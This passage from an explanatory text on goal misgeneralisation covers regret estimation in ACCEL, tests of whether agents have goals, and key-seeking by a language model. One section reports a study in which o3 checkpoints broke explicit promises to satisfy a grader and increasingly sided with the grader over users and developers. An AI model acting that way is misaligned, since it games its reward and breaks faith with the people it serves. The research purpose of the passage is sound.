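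The main difficulty is estimating regret, because the best possible return in a level is usually unknown. The practical estimate substitutes the highest return the agent has achieved there. If an agent has opened only one of a level's three chests in every attempt, its best return equals its latest, so its estimated regret is zero even though it could have opened two more.

This is probably why ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in keys and chests when it used the practical estimate. When the researchers instead calculated the best possible return exactly, ACCEL was robust in all three tasks, even with one distinguishing level in 100,000. That calculation is feasible in a small grid but not in most real tasks.

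The adversary must also be able to find distinguishing levels. When the original distribution contained none, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. The reward must also be correct in these unusual levels, or the agent will learn the wrong goal from them too.

### When the proxy is the grader's approval

A language model might learn to pursue a proxy such as the approval of the grader, the automated process that scores its answers during training. A model that tries to please the grader and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Adding more varied tasks may not distinguish them, because a model that correctly anticipates the grader gets full reward on every task. Its regret, measured by the grader's scores, would also be zero, so an adversary that searches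 for tasks with high regret would find none.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believe about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards completing the task and that the developer's leadership prefers honesty, while the other's reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

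The models were checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents stated that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time when they stated that it rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers as training continued. Their choices between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

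This test is similar to moving the coin, but it changes the model's beliefs instead of its environment. The difference between the two copies' rates is more informative than either rate alone, because the documents also draw attention to honesty in general. The test does not show why the late checkpoint followed the grader. The checkpoint might value approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

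### Does the agent really have a goal?

The researchers describe the CoinRun agent's behaviour as "move right", but other descriptions may fit as well. The permeable wall test ruled out one of them, "go to the wall". Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such tests cannot in general determine which description is correct. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and one can always add an untested condition to the proposed goal. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property of a system, and that measures of it show only how well a formal model fits the system.

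In the original test, which had a yellow gem and a red line, the rules "go to the gem", "go to yellow things" and "go to whatever shows up in the green channel" all pick the gem, because yellow shows up in the green channel and red does not. If the line is green instead, the first two rules still pick the gem, but the third fits either object.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, accept that the answer depends on the observer but give a way to calculate it. A device is a system described by a direct mapping from inputs to actions, and an agent is one described by a function that it optimises. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

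P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device))

where each probability on the right is an average over many possible goals or mappings. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo can play well without searching ahead. It is entirely reactive, but "it wants to win" is a far simpler description than a list of its weights.

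Langosco and colleagues based their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation on this idea. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward is low but the agent description predicts its behaviour better than the device description. They checked the definition on a 20 × 20 grid. A path to the goal's old location had a probability above 99.9% of coming from an agent, while a mostly random path had a probability of about 7%.

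However, the researchers generated these paths with fixed rules that imitate each kind of behaviour, so the check does not show how the trained ProcGen agents would score. The calculation also quickly becomes intractable in complex environments. It isn't obvious whether the CoinRun agent pursues a goal or only reacts, since "run right and jump over obstacles" is equally simple as either. The case for a goal is clearer with the maze agent, because it finds its way to the corner in unfamiliar mazes, and a list of reactions that did the same would be long.

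*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) also judges a goal by how well it predicts behaviour, and offers a score instead of a choice between two categories. Rajcic and Søgaard object that such a score is uninformative when the agent cannot affect the goal. In a maze without cheese, a mouse that searches for cheese and one that wanders at random would get the same score.

In Brown and Young's results, one score per object predicted the agents' choices too well for the agents to have been reacting haphazardly to unfamiliar objects. But coherent preferences are weak evidence of a goal in any richer sense, since an agent that always walked towards the object with the most red in it would also be perfectly coherent. Mini and colleagues' agent shows that a preference can also depend on distance, which a single score per object leaves out.

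Behaviour is even harder to interpret in a language model, which may bring assumptions from its earlier training. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, GPT-OSS-20B navigated grids that sometimes contained a useless key. It picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When the key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model picked it up 67.3% of the time. The model may have acquired a goal of collecting keys, or it may have assumed that it would need a key later.

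Evidence from inside the network can help decide between such explanations. When Mini and colleagues edited the channels that track the cheese, the maze agent often went to the location they had chosen. This links the agent's goal to a specific signal that affects its behaviour, but it does not show how broad the goal is. For example, the same signal might also respond to other yellow objects.
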